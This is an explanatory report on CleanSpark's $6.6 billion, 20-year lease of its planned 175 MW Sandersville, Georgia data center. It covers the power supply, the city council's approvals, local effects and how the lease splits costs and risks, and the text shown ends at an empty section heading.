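# CleanSpark's data center campus in Sandersville, Georgia, and its $6.6 billion lease

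## What CleanSpark signed in July 2026

CleanSpark is a Nasdaq-listed American company that mines bitcoin and has more recently started developing data centers, which are buildings that power and cool large numbers of computers. On July 14, 2026, CleanSpark (2026) announced that it had leased its campus in Sandersville, a small city in central Georgia, to a technology company for 20 years. CleanSpark expects about $6.6 billion in rent from the lease.

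CleanSpark keeps the tenant's name confidential. It describes the tenant as a leading global technology company of "high-investment grade", meaning its credit rating is well above the lowest one considered low risk. The tenant has the option to extend the lease twice, by five years each time. Both extensions would bring the total to about $11.6 billion over 30 years.

In return, CleanSpark must provide 175 megawatts (MW) of power for the tenant's computers, in buildings that did not exist when the parties signed the lease. Construction was under way in early December 2026, and CleanSpark expects to hand over the first space in the fourth quarter of 2027.

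The same tenant also signed a letter of intent for CleanSpark's 718 acres in Texas, which have up to 885 MW of "secured and planned" power. CleanSpark agreed to negotiate only with that tenant for a time, but the period ended without a lease. *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, attributes this to regulatory changes in Texas and reports that CleanSpark was still talking to the tenant and other possible customers in November. The $6.6 billion covers Sandersville alone.

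### What the figures measure

Three of the terms describe the site:

- Critical IT load is the electric power available to the tenant's computers themselves. At Sandersville this is the 175 MW.
- Gross capacity is all the power the site can draw, including what the cooling uses and what the electrical equipment loses on the way. Matt Schultz, CleanSpark's chief executive, put it at nearly 250 MW on the August 6 earnings call, as CleanSpark's *Q3FY26 Financial Results Transcript* (2026) records. The tenant's computers can therefore use about 70% of the total.
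- A data hall is a room or building section filled with computers, which the landlord finishes and delivers as a unit. The date in late 2027 applies to the first hall. It is not a date for the whole 175 MW.

The contract is a triple-net lease, under which the tenant generally pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* (2026). Someone renting a house on those terms would pay the property tax, insure the house and replace a broken boiler, costs the landlord usually covers.

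This is why CleanSpark expects almost all of the rent to become net operating income (NOI), which is rent minus the property's running costs, before interest, depreciation and income tax. It estimates an average of about $330 million a year, or $6.6 billion divided by 20. For comparison, the whole company had revenue of $577 million in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026, according to CoinLab's *CleanSpark posts $987M annual loss, may sell BTC above output* (2026).

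NOI is not profit. CleanSpark first has to build the data center, which it estimates will cost $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion in total. It plans to borrow most of that, and the interest will come out of the rent. The $6.6 billion is contracted revenue, the sum of all rent due over the term. It is not discounted, so a dollar due in the 2040s counts as much as a dollar due in the first year.

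### What CleanSpark was before

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner of each round adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and collects new bitcoin and fees. Because all miners earn the same currency for the same calculation, much of a miner's advantage comes from cheap electricity. The larger companies have spent years securing sites that have it.

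CleanSpark started in clean energy and bought its first bitcoin mine in 2020. That mine had about 0.1% of the computing power then used to mine bitcoin, according to *Inside CleanSpark’s FY 2025 earnings call* (Spears, 2025). Five years later, after many acquisitions, the company ran more than 266,000 machines and had a 4.5% share of bitcoin's computing power. In fiscal 2025 it mined 7,873 bitcoin and made a net profit of $364.5 million.

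The first signs of a change came in October 2025, when CleanSpark hired a former executive of Humain, a Saudi AI company, to lead its data center expansion and began to review its Georgia sites for conversion, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). At first, Schultz called the change "an expansion, not a pivot" and said mining would always be at the company's core. In CleanSpark's results release of February 5, 2026, the finance chief, Gary Vecchiarelli, wrote that the company was "no longer a single-track business". By the August call, Schultz was referring to "our legacy Bitcoin mining business".

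CleanSpark's standard description of itself also shifted toward data centers. In its annual results of November 2025, CleanSpark (2025) still called itself "America's Bitcoin Miner" as well as a data center developer. The July 2026 announcement omitted the slogan, and in its next annual results CleanSpark (2026) introduced itself simply as a "market leading data center developer". Its business had changed less, since mining still brought in the revenue in November 2026 and the company had yet to deliver a data hall.

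### Why a technology company would rent from a miner

A miner owns land that is already connected to the electricity grid. On the August call, Schultz argued that the supply of computing is limited by a shortage of large-scale connected power on land that can hold a full campus, not by a shortage of chips or capital. He has a financial interest in this view because his company has such land to rent out. Bernstein analysts gave the general point some outside support in May, when they named CleanSpark and several other miners as beneficiaries of demand for AI infrastructure and cited more than $90 billion in AI data center deals, The Block reported.

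Miners got these connections because they can start buying power quickly, which makes them convenient customers for a utility. Schultz said that CleanSpark can set up modular mining equipment and begin paying for power within 90 days, while a data center takes years to build. He also said, according to Spears, that the company once won a site against a "trillion dollar hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud computing companies) because it promised the utility to start buying power in six months instead of two to three years.

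Miners can also stop quickly. A utility with new generation sometimes offers the power on an interruptible basis at first, which means it may cut the customer off for a limited number of hours a year. Schultz gave 90 hours as an example, and said that such supply can become firm once the new generation has proved reliable. The miner takes the early power, keeps the connection, and can switch the power to a new building if a data center tenant comes along later.

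### Why CleanSpark has to build a new data center

Little besides the grid connection carries over from a mine. The mining machines themselves are of no use to the tenant, because their chips can do only the one calculation that bitcoin requires. The buildings and equipment around them differ too:

- Cooling. CleanSpark's mining machines at Sandersville sit in immersion-cooled pods, small modular units in which a fluid carries the heat away. A data center needs a permanent cooling plant, with pumps and piping that match the tenant's own servers.
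- Networking. A mining machine works alone and exchanges very little data with the outside world, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. Servers that work together on one job pass large amounts of data among themselves, which takes dense fiber cabling inside the halls and high-capacity lines to the site.
- Uptime. A mine that loses power loses the income of those hours and little else. CleanSpark (2024) even advertised its ability to cut consumption in very cold or very hot weather as a service to local grids. A data center tenant normally expects power around the clock, and the landlord has to install backup equipment for the times when the grid fails.

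CleanSpark therefore bought a separate 122-acre parcel down the road from the mine. Harry Sudock, its chief business officer, told analysts that apart from the substation, which was already live, the project is "a true greenfield build", meaning construction on undeveloped land. The mine can keep running during construction, and CleanSpark intends to mine at Sandersville until the day the power switches over, then move the pods to other sites.

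### Timeline

- September 9, 2022: CleanSpark (2022) agreed to buy the Sandersville mine from Mawson Infrastructure Group for up to $33 million. The site had 80 MW of capacity at the time and plans for 230 MW.
- October 8, 2022: The purchase took effect. CleanSpark (2022) took over nearly 6,500 mining machines with the site, along with Mawson's staff there.
- June 2024: CleanSpark bought five small mines elsewhere in Georgia, of 8 to 15 MW each. Sandersville did not yet have all of its planned power.
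- November 25, 2025: CleanSpark published its results for fiscal 2025. Schultz named Sandersville and a newly acquired Texas site as the first targets for AI computing.
- January 2026: CleanSpark completed the purchase of the 122-acre parcel.
- May 2026: Schultz told analysts that all 250 MW at Sandersville were live, according to Barchart's *CleanSpark Q2 earnings call highlights*, and that several parties had shown interest in the site.
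- July 14, 2026: CleanSpark announced the lease.
- August 6, 2026: Schultz said that the company had ordered and prepaid the data center equipment with the longest delivery times.
- September 17, 2026: CleanSpark (2026) proposed to sell $2.227 billion of senior secured notes, bonds with a first claim on pledged assets, to pay for the construction.
- November 24, 2026: CleanSpark published its results for fiscal 2026. It reported a net loss of $987.1 million and had by then fully funded the Georgia project, wrote Baird (2026), in *Bitcoin miner CleanSpark swings to $987 million annual loss*.

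The loss in the last entry has little to do with Sandersville. CoinLab reported that about two-thirds of the swing from the previous year's profit came from a lower valuation of the company's bitcoin, which doesn't affect its cash until it sells. Weaker mining accounts for part of the rest. Fourth-quarter revenue fell 46% from a year earlier, to $120.9 million. The loss still matters because CleanSpark has a year or more to go before its first delivery as a landlord. It held 13,530 bitcoin at the end of September, worth about $1.1 billion, and Vecchiarelli said in November that it might sell slightly more than it mines to pay for growth.

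### How the market reacted, and what CleanSpark has not disclosed

CleanSpark's shares rose on the announcement. They had closed at $12.36 on Monday, July 13, and The Block reported that they traded at about $14.45 before the market opened on Tuesday, a rise of more than 15%. The buyers were relying on CleanSpark's own summary of the terms.

The law firm Davis Polk has since confirmed the lease's term, power, rent and delivery date in *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*. The firm acted for CleanSpark's side, so its account is not independent evidence of the deal's value. It describes its client as "an affiliate of CleanSpark", so the landlord in the contract may be a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

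Four things remained undisclosed in early December 2026:

- the tenant's name;
- the text of the lease, which CleanSpark summarized in a few lines and did not attach to its announcement;
- the rent for each year (CleanSpark says that the rent rises annually, but gives neither the first year's rent nor the percentage);
- what the tenant will use the computers for.

CleanSpark's only statement about the tenant's plans is that the site will serve "a range of computing workloads". This could include training AI models, running finished models for customers or ordinary cloud computing. News reports tend to call the contract an AI lease, and that may well be right. Schultz talks about AI campuses when he explains the demand for sites like this one, and the risk warnings in the July announcement mention changes in the need for infrastructure for AI and high-performance computing.

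## Securing the land and power at Sandersville

Before CleanSpark could sign a tenant, it needed a large supply of electricity and enough land nearby for a data center. It got the electricity by buying a bitcoin mine in 2022 and expanding it, and later got the land from a local public authority.

Sandersville is the seat of Washington County. CleanSpark also owns a bitcoin mine in the city of Washington, about 50 miles north in a different county. It agreed to buy the two sites within about a month of each other, so their figures are easy to mix up.

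| | Sandersville | City of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase announced | September 2022 | August 2022 |
| Price without the mining machines | up to $33 million | $16.2 million |
| Capacity at purchase | 80 MW | 36 MW |
| Capacity in August 2026 | nearly 250 MW | 86 MW |
| Part of the July 2026 lease | yes | no |

Albany CEO's *CleanSpark Acquires Plug-in Ready Bitcoin Mining Facility in Georgia* (2022) gives the purchase figures for the Washington site. Schultz gave the site's current capacity on the August 2026 earnings call, which is transcribed bilingually in StatementDog's *CleanSpark, Inc. (CLSK) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He added that CleanSpark had submitted a study for expanding the site by up to 500 MW, which is separate from the $6.6 billion lease.

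### From one acre to 248 MW

Mining in Sandersville began on one acre of the city's industrial park and expanded to another 10 acres in 2020. Jayson Johnston of the Development Authority of Washington County, which sold CleanSpark its new land, told the city council this on July 20, 2026, according to the minutes in the City of Sandersville's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026).

Mawson Infrastructure Group owned the mine by 2022 and wanted to concentrate on its sites in Pennsylvania and Texas. CleanSpark agreed to pay up to $42.5 million, of which $9.5 million was for mining machines and the rest for the site. CleanSpark paid $26.5 million in cash at closing. The remainder consisted of CleanSpark shares, promissory notes and payments that depended on later conditions.

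The site cost at most about $410,000 per megawatt of existing capacity, close to the $450,000 that CleanSpark paid in Washington. The price was low partly because CleanSpark bought the site in a year when bitcoin's price had fallen steeply. Schultz said in August that the purchase came during "challenging political and economic times for the prior owner". $33 million is less than 2% of the $1.75 billion or more that the data center will cost, although CleanSpark also had to pay for the mine's later expansion.

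That expansion took longer than planned. In September 2022, CleanSpark expected to add 150 MW by late 2023. The directory page *CleanSpark Sandersville*, from Data Center Map, gives early 2024 as the expected date. In June 2024, CleanSpark put its capacity in Georgia at about 300 MW and expected to pass 400 MW once five small mines totaling 60 MW had opened and Sandersville had its full power supply. By that count, Sandersville still lacked roughly 40 MW or more.

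Schultz told analysts in May 2026 that the whole site was live. The project therefore missed the 2022 target by at least half a year, although the work was much simpler than building a data center. It is not clear who caused the delay. A miner depends on the utility for new power but may also choose to wait when mining pays poorly.

The city's records support the figure "nearly 250 MW". At a council working session on August 17, 2026, Keith Porterfield, an attorney who was helping explain the power contract, said CleanSpark couldn't exceed the 248 MW it already had. This is better evidence than the company's rounded number because it comes from a discussion of the contract with the supplier.

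### The 122 acres down the road

CleanSpark approached the Development Authority about buying its 122 acres in Industrial Park West. Johnston said negotiations began in 2025.

The minutes leave some doubt about when CleanSpark bought the land. The company dates the purchase to January 2026, but the clerk's summary of Johnston's July talk describes the authority as still holding the land. Four weeks later, City Manager Kandice Hartley told the council that CleanSpark had already bought it. The clerk probably summarized the history of the sale in the present tense. The county's deed records would show the date of the sale.

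Council Member Mayme Dennis thought the parcel was too large. She worried that CleanSpark would use it to add more data centers, and wanted the power contract to limit the acreage. Porterfield replied that the contract's 248 MW limit restricts how much equipment CleanSpark can run, however much land it owns.

CleanSpark's plans for Texas suggest that 122 acres is not unusually large for this much power. Sandersville would have 248 MW on 122 acres, or about 2 MW per acre. CleanSpark lists 271 acres for nearly 300 MW at its Sealy site, or 1.1 MW per acre, and 447 acres for up to 600 MW at Brazoria, or 1.3 MW per acre. But the limit lasts only as long as the contract, and the city and CleanSpark could raise it by amendment, so Dennis's concern is about what a future council might agree to.

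### How the electricity reaches the site

The City of Sandersville sells CleanSpark its electricity. Like many towns in Georgia, it runs its own electric utility. The city council votes on changes to the contract with CleanSpark.

CleanSpark's site can use several times as much power as all of the Sandersville utility's other customers combined. Data Center Map puts the city's own use at 25 MW, a tenth of what the site can draw. It gives no source for this figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible for a town of this size.

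The power takes these steps:

- A transmission line carries it to the site at high voltage, which keeps losses low over long distances.
- At the mine's substation, transformers lower the voltage.
- Local lines carry the power from the substation to the mining pods, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again for the machines.
- For the data center, CleanSpark needs new lines from the substation to the 122-acre parcel, and new electrical equipment once they get there.

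CleanSpark has said the least about the last step. Sudock, the chief business officer, treated the existing substation as part of the project, which implies that the data center will use it. Neither the July announcement nor the council minutes give the route of the new lines, their voltage or a completion date.

The minutes are clearer about who pays. Keenan Howard, the city attorney, told the council that CleanSpark would bear the whole cost of the new infrastructure. Johnston had said the same about the cost of moving to the new site. This protects the utility's other customers from the construction bill, but the city could still lose its largest source of electricity sales if the data center opens late or the tenant leaves. The minutes do not mention a guarantee for that case.

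CleanSpark's data center has to take over the mine's 248 MW supply, so the mine must shut down as the new halls start up. In July, Johnston said there was no agreement for additional power, and the limit discussed in August was the existing one.

### Why 248 MW supports only 175 MW of computing

The site's 248 MW is about 1.4 times the 175 MW that the tenant's machines can use. CleanSpark has set aside the remaining 73 MW for everything else.

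Most of that 73 MW is for cooling. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, which pumps, fans and often chillers have to remove. Some power is lost as heat before it reaches the computers, in the transformers and in the battery systems that bridge short outages. Lighting, offices and security use a little more.

A bitcoin mine uses far less power for overhead than a data center does. In 2022, CleanSpark planned to run 70,000 machines on 230 MW, or about 3.3 kilowatts each. Machines of that generation use about 3 kilowatts by themselves. The data center's higher overhead is why a mine of almost 250 MW becomes a data center of 175 MW on the same grid connection.

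The ratio of 1.4 describes the worst hour of the year. Engineers have to allow for a very hot afternoon when every server is busy and the cooling plant is running at full capacity. The batteries may also be recharging after an outage. Total power demand has to stay under the contract's limit, with some margin for error.

The site's average draw will be lower than its 248 MW maximum, so an estimate of yearly electricity use that assumes 248 MW around the clock will probably be too high. For example, if the tenant used 80% of its 175 MW on average, or 140 MW, and overhead added 20% to that, the site would draw 168 MW, about two-thirds of its maximum. These percentages are illustrative, since CleanSpark has not published a forecast.

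CleanSpark may not be able to keep the unused power for its own mining machines, because Schultz described the lease as covering the entire campus, including the gross capacity.

### Whether the supply is firm or interruptible

Interruptible power is usually cheaper than firm power, which a utility must deliver at all times except when something breaks. An interruptible contract normally sets how much warning the utility must give before cutting power.

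CleanSpark has at least some interruptible supply at Sandersville. On October 5, 2026, the city council voted unanimously to enter into an "interruptible power agreement" with the company. The minutes give only the agreement's title and the vote, so they don't show how much of the 248 MW it covers or whether it applies to the data center.

The interruptible contract could be for the mine alone, which was the only large power user on the site in October. Miners often buy interruptible power, and CleanSpark had such contracts at the five small Georgia mines it bought in 2024. If the contract covers only the mine, the data center could still have firm power under the main contract, which the council had amended in August.

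The agreement could also cover the whole site, including the future data center. Describing CleanSpark's general approach, Schultz has said that such supply can later become firm, but he did not say that this would happen at Sandersville.

The difference matters to a tenant because data center operators commonly aim for at least 99.99% uptime, or less than an hour of downtime a year. Schultz's example of 90 hours of interruptions would leave the site without grid power for about 1% of the year, which a miner can tolerate.

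Backup generators could supply power during interruptions. A data center needs them anyway for grid failures, so interruptible power doesn't necessarily require more generators. But they would run far more often and burn more fuel, and air-quality permits usually limit their hours. Utilities also tend to interrupt supply during heat waves and cold snaps, and the cooling plant needs the most power during a heat wave.

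CleanSpark says it chose Sandersville partly for its "reliable, low-cost power". In the same announcement, it warns investors that power may not be available to complete the project and that the supply could be interrupted after construction. Many of the warnings companies give investors are standard, so these are weak evidence of a specific problem.

Reading the two agreements would answer most of these questions. Both were attached to the council's agendas, and anyone can request them under Georgia's Open Records Act, though the city may be able to withhold some commercial terms. The main points to check are whether the interruptible agreement names the new parcel, how many hours of interruption it permits, whether CleanSpark can convert the supply to firm power, and when the contract ends. The lease runs for 20 years, so a shorter power contract would leave someone exposed to new prices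 or terms.

### What the live connection was worth

The existing connection saves CleanSpark little money. On the August call, Paul Golding, an analyst at Macquarie Capital, asked whether what was already on the site lowered the estimated construction cost. Sudock said the benefit was "very modest" and came from the substation. He considered the costs otherwise directly comparable with those of any project on undeveloped land. He had little reason to understate a saving to investors, so the answer is credible.

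The connection saves time. Sudock called it "a critical piece" in finding a tenant, because the power was already flowing. Opening one year earlier would bring forward a year's rent. The rent averages about $330 million a year but rises annually, so it will be below that average in the first years.

Texas is a useful comparison because the same tenant negotiated with CleanSpark over sites in both states. The Sealy site already had approval from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, when CleanSpark bought it. ERCOT then introduced a new review process in January 2026, and Sealy needed another final decision before it could connect. In early August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data center projects waiting for a grid connection in the state.

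Sandersville needed no such decision for its existing 248 MW, and the tenant signed a lease there, while the exclusive negotiating period in Texas ended without one. The sites also differ in other ways, including size, so the connection may not fully explain the different outcomes. But Schultz said that the audit had made sites outside Texas significantly more valuable to customers who wanted to open in 2027 or 2028, and that inquiries about the Washington site had increased within 48 hours.

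### How the city approved the power agreements

CleanSpark announced the lease before the city had finished approving the power arrangements. The council dealt with the project at three meetings in the following months:

- July 20: Johnston presented the expansion plans during the public comment period, six days after the announcement. The council did not vote on them.
- August 17: The council approved a second amendment to CleanSpark's electricity contract by 3 votes to 2. Dennis and Deborah Brown voted against it.
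- October 5: The council approved the interruptible power agreement unanimously. Brown, who had opposed the August amendment, proposed the motion.

One changed vote would have defeated the August amendment. It's hard to say how much damage that would have done, because CleanSpark already had a contract for 248 MW and the minutes don't show what the amendment changed, apart from a discussion of who would pay for new infrastructure. At the least, the tenant had committed to a site where CleanSpark, its landlord, still needed the council's cooperation.

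The city council matters more here than it would in most of Georgia because the state's Public Service Commission does not set the rates of city-owned utilities. The commission regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company, and has set rules for that company's very large customers. In Sandersville, the elected council decides the terms, while the city also earns money from selling the power.

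The minutes from July 20 to October 5 record no zoning vote that names CleanSpark, possibly because the land was already in an industrial park. On July 20, the council annexed three other parcels for industrial use, but they belonged to Sandersville Railroad and BJT Partners, and the minutes don't connect them with the data center.

### Taxes, jobs, water and local objections

Most of what is publicly known about the local effects comes from people with a stake in the project. In CleanSpark's announcement, Mayor Jimmy Andrews, whose city sells the company its power, praised it for "providing job market stability, tax revenue, and broad support". Johnston, whose authority sold CleanSpark the land, called the company a good steward of the community that had helped many local nonprofits. Neither gave a figure for tax revenue or jobs.

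Land owned by a public authority generally brings in no property tax, and Johnston said the sale would add the 122 acres to the tax rolls. The buildings should be worth far more than the land. Under the triple-net lease, the tenant would pay the property tax.

How much it pays will depend on any local tax break, and CleanSpark's announcement mentions none. The council's November 2 agenda listed an agreement with the county, the school district and the Development Authority. A property tax deal would probably involve those bodies, but the agenda doesn't give the agreement's subject or mention CleanSpark, so the agreement may be about something else.

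Georgia also offers data centers tax incentives, mainly a sales tax exemption on equipment. In 2024, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a bill that would have suspended incentives for new projects, according to Atlanta Business Chronicle's *Bitcoin Miner CleanSpark Buys Five Georgia Data Centers*. The exemption could be worth a lot at Sandersville, where the tenant will need enough computers to use 175 MW. It is not public whether the project qualifies or whether CleanSpark or the tenant has applied.

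Mining has created few jobs for the money invested. The Sandersville mine had 80 MW of power and just over 20 workers when CleanSpark bought it. At the time, the company claimed more than 75 jobs across Georgia and over $275 million of investment in the state, including equipment, which is more than $3.5 million per job. A data center needs more maintenance than a mine and many more people during construction, but CleanSpark has not published an estimate for either.

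Johnston told the council that the data center would use a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates the same water. This can greatly reduce water consumption, but the system still has to remove heat from the water. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, would use little water but more electricity, while cooling towers would evaporate water continuously. The minutes do not record which design CleanSpark has chosen or how much water it will need. Sudock said in August that the industry had cut water use "to near zero", but he was speaking about data centers in general.

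The city already had other water problems. At the August 3 meeting, a resident complained of brown tap water, and Hartley said the city planned to deal with it the following year. Two weeks later, the council approved $78,620 to repair a well whose screen was 60% to 80% blocked. Nobody at those meetings linked either problem to CleanSpark.

Johnston also addressed noise, a common complaint about bitcoin mines. He said an earlier measurement had found CleanSpark quieter than neighboring industries. The minutes don't include the date or decibel level. The measurement was of the mine, so it is little help in predicting noise from a data center on a different parcel with a large cooling plant and backup generators.

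Three residents spoke about the project on July 20. One gave the council a letter asking for information and transparency, and said she wished the public had heard Johnston's explanation earlier. Another asked questions and a third expressed concern, but the minutes do not record the details. By that date, CleanSpark had, by its own account, owned the land for about six months, and it had signed the tenant. No member of the public commented at the August and October meetings where the council voted on the power agreements.

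## Agreeing lease terms with an unnamed tenant

CleanSpark pays to build the Sandersville data center, and the tenant pays to run it. CleanSpark has warned that it could lose some of the rent, or the whole lease, if it misses certain deadlines. It has not announced the deadlines or how much rent it could lose.

### What CleanSpark has to deliver

On the August earnings call, Ladenburg Thalmann analyst Jon Hickman asked what CleanSpark owes the tenant. Schultz answered that the lease is for a powered data center and that "once we turn over the keys, we basically walk away", according to StatementDog's transcript. He added that CleanSpark would not have to cut the grass or change light bulbs.

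According to Sudock, CleanSpark builds the power line from the substation, the building's shell, and the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. The "white space", the floor area where the computers stand, is outside its scope. The tenant brings the computers, which will probably cost more than the building if they are AI servers.

Schultz said CleanSpark had since agreed to do some "TFO work" on top of the initial lease. The abbreviation probably stands for tenant fit-out, which would mean preparing the white space with racks, cabling and cooling connections. He did not say how much work this involves, who pays for it, or whether the estimate of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt includes it.

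### Who bears each cost and risk

In the table, "disclosed" means CleanSpark has stated the arrangement publicly. "Implied" means the arrangement is normal for a triple-net lease or follows from CleanSpark's role as the builder, but CleanSpark has not confirmed it.

| Cost or risk | Who bears it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax, insurance and maintenance after handover | Tenant | Disclosed |
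| Replacement of worn-out equipment | Tenant | Disclosed |
| Repairs to the roof and structure | Tenant | Implied |
| Electricity | Tenant | Implied |
| Property tax and insurance during construction | CleanSpark | Implied |
| Construction overruns | CleanSpark, at least in part | Implied |
| Late delivery | CleanSpark | Disclosed, without amounts |
| Power cuts after handover | Not clear | Unknown |
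| Lost rent after a fire or storm | Not clear | Unknown |

Some of the backup batteries, pumps and chillers will wear out and need replacing during the 20-year lease, which is a large expense. In CleanSpark's transcript of the August call, Schultz included "maintenance CapEx", meaning large replacements like these, among the tenant's costs. Sudock said CleanSpark was also not responsible for maintaining the substation or the new power line, but he didn't say whether the tenant or the city's utility would do it.

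Neither executive mentioned electricity by name, but Schultz said that all operating costs pass through to the tenant. Otherwise, CleanSpark would have to pay for about 1.5 million megawatt-hours a year, based on the average draw of 168 MW used in the earlier example. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $88 million a year, more than a quarter of the average rent.

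However, the city's power contract is with CleanSpark. Either the tenant takes over that contract, or CleanSpark keeps paying the city and collects the money from the tenant. In the second case, CleanSpark would still owe the city if the tenant paid late.

CleanSpark probably also bears the risk that construction costs more than planned. Some leases for new buildings set the rent as a percentage of the final cost, so an overrun raises the rent. CleanSpark's lease doesn't appear to work that way, because the company gives a single total for the rent, about $6.6 billion, even though its low and high cost estimates differ by $350 million. The construction contract may pass part of an overrun on to the builder, and the tenant normally pays for changes it requests.

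### How a gross lease or a hosting contract would differ

In a gross lease, the tenant pays one rent and the landlord covers the running costs out of it. A modified gross lease splits those costs between them. If property taxes or insurance premiums rise faster than expected, the landlord earns less under a gross lease but the same under a triple-net lease.

Under a hosting contract, the customer owns the computers, but the site's operator houses and powers them and keeps the facility running for a fee. The operator employs the technicians and typically owes the customer a credit if service falls below an agreed standard. Bitcoin miners know this model well because some of them host machines for others.

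Hosting would bring in more revenue per megawatt than a triple-net lease, but CleanSpark would be responsible for running the data center. It has no record of doing that for a customer who expects almost uninterrupted service. Under the triple-net lease, the tenant runs the data center and presumably has plenty of experience doing so.

Some data center leases combine these forms by including service standards and reducing the rent when the landlord misses them. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advises developers and lenders, recommends putting such standards in a separate operating agreement so that the rent stays fixed. Schultz's remark about walking away suggests that CleanSpark has no such duties at Sandersville, but he was summarizing a long contract in one sentence.

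### Whether nearly all of the rent becomes NOI

CleanSpark's estimate of $330 million a year in net operating income equals the average rent, so it appears to deduct nothing for running costs. Both figures are rounded, so the estimate could still account for a few million dollars of costs a year.

That margin is plausible for this kind of lease. CleanSpark will still have to send invoices, deal with the lenders and check that the tenant maintains the building properly, but those expenses are small next to the rent. The margin applies only after the handover and while there is a tenant. If the data center is empty, CleanSpark has to pay the taxes and insurance itself.

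A tenant who pays the running costs directly will offer less rent than one who expects the landlord to pay them, so a high margin doesn't mean that the rent is high. Schultz put the margin on a modified gross lease at 80% or 85%. At those margins, a landlord would need rent of about $388 million to $413 million a year, or $7.8 billion to $8.3 billion over 20 years, to end up with the same $330 million a year.

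NOI also omits several large costs:

- Interest. CleanSpark (2026) priced $2.276 billion of notes on September 18, and each percentage point of interest on that sum costs about $23 million a year.
- Depreciation, the accounting charge for the wear of buildings and equipment. If CleanSpark spread a cost of $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion evenly over 20 years, the charge would be roughly $88 million to $105 million a year. The real schedule will differ, since buildings last longer than batteries.
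- Head office. The rent has to help pay for executives, lawyers, auditors and the staff who look for new sites.
- Income tax, which depends on the profit that remains and on any past losses that CleanSpark can deduct.

Repaying the debt also takes cash, although accountants don't count repayment as an expense. The claim of a nearly 100% margin is therefore credible for the property, but it is little help in estimating how much CleanSpark's shareholders will earn.

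### What happens if CleanSpark misses a deadline

The lease sets milestones that CleanSpark has to complete on time. In the risk statement at the end of its July announcement, CleanSpark names two, obtaining the financing and completing construction, and indicates that there are others. If it is late, the consequences "could include rent abatements and/or termination of the lease agreement". An abatement is a temporary reduction or suspension of rent. CleanSpark also mentions other lease conditions it has to meet, but doesn't describe them.

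CleanSpark has probably met the financing milestone. It priced the notes about two months after signing, and CFi.CN reported in November that the project was fully financed. The construction milestones are still ahead. The late-2027 date for the first data hall is CleanSpark's forecast, and the lease deadline may be later.

A delay would reduce CleanSpark's income even without a penalty because rent would start later. Rent for the whole campus averages about $900,000 a day. The loss from a late first hall would be smaller because that hall is only part of the campus and rent is lower in the early years.

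An abatement would add to the rent lost during the delay itself. If the lease gave the tenant one rent-free day for each day of delay, a hall that opened 60 days late would earn nothing for 120 days after the planned date. Such clauses are commonly written this way, but CleanSpark hasn't said how its own works.

The effect of a delay also depends on when the 20 years begin. If they run from the actual handover of each hall, a delay mostly postpones the rent, but if they run from a fixed date, CleanSpark loses that rent for good.

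Termination is the more serious threat, because CleanSpark would be left with the debt and a partly finished building designed for the departed tenant. A right to terminate for long delays is still reasonable, since the tenant can't wait indefinitely for computing space. The important details are how late CleanSpark can be before the right applies, and whether one late hall would let the tenant cancel the lease on all of them. Clifford Chance advises landlords to limit any termination right to the affected phase and to attach a fee that covers the outstanding debt.

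The firm is stricter about termination for convenience, a right to leave without giving a reason, which it calls "a non-starter" for a landlord who wants a good credit rating on its bonds. CleanSpark has not mentioned such a right at Sandersville. That it sold the notes is mild evidence that none exists, because buyers lending more than $2 billion against the rent would want to know whether the tenant could leave at will.

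CleanSpark and the tenant could dispute who is responsible for a delay. CleanSpark is working with the tenant's preferred construction manager and general contractor, and Schultz said the tenant and the contractor had successfully worked together before. That should reduce the risk of building something the tenant doesn't want, but CleanSpark lists its dependence on a third party for the development among its risks. Normally, a landlord is responsible for its contractor's delays, even when the tenant recommended the contractor, and the tenant is responsible for late changes to the design.

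### Power cuts after the handover

The cause of a power cut would probably determine who pays for it. If a backup generator fails because of poor maintenance, the tenant probably bears the loss under a triple-net lease, since the tenant maintains the generators. If a construction defect causes the power cut, the tenant might have a claim against CleanSpark or the contractor.

The risk of power cuts by the utility is harder to assign. Clifford Chance recommends that the landlord not be in breach when the grid fails to deliver, that any rent reduction be proportional and capped, and that the tenant not be able to terminate for this reason. A tenant would prefer more protection. CleanSpark has not said which side got its preferred terms.

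The city's records don't settle whether the data center will have interruptible power, but the August call offers some evidence that it won't. Hickman said that the community had benefited from being able to interrupt the mine's supply and that this would end with the data center. Sudock didn't correct him, and agreed that the utility was losing some of its ability to reduce demand at short notice. He said that a larger tax base, more jobs and more predictable demand would make up for it.

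That answer suggests the data center's supply will be mostly firm. It would also be consistent with the interruptible agreement that the city council approved in October covering only the mine. But Sudock spoke two months before the vote, and he said only that the utility would lose "some" of the flexibility.

### Where to find the full terms

The first places to look for the text of the lease are CleanSpark's Form 8-K from July 2026 and its annual report from November 2026, both filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A listed company generally has to report a major contract outside its ordinary business on Form 8-K within four business days. It usually has to file the contract too, either then or with a later periodic report, but may black out confidential terms that are not material to investors.

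The most useful clauses would be:

- the definition of the start date, and whether each hall has its own;
- the last date on which CleanSpark can deliver before the tenant may terminate;
- the formula for rent abatements, and any cap on them;
- how much notice the tenant must give to use an extension option, and how the parties set the rent for the extra years;
- whether the tenant may transfer the lease to another company;
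- any guarantee from a parent company.

The tenant's name might also appear in Washington County's deed records. Parties to a long lease often record a short memorandum of it so that lenders and later buyers of the land know the lease exists. The memorandum would normally name the parties but leave out the rent. The named tenant could be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, which technology companies often use to keep a project quiet.

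### The tenant's anonymity

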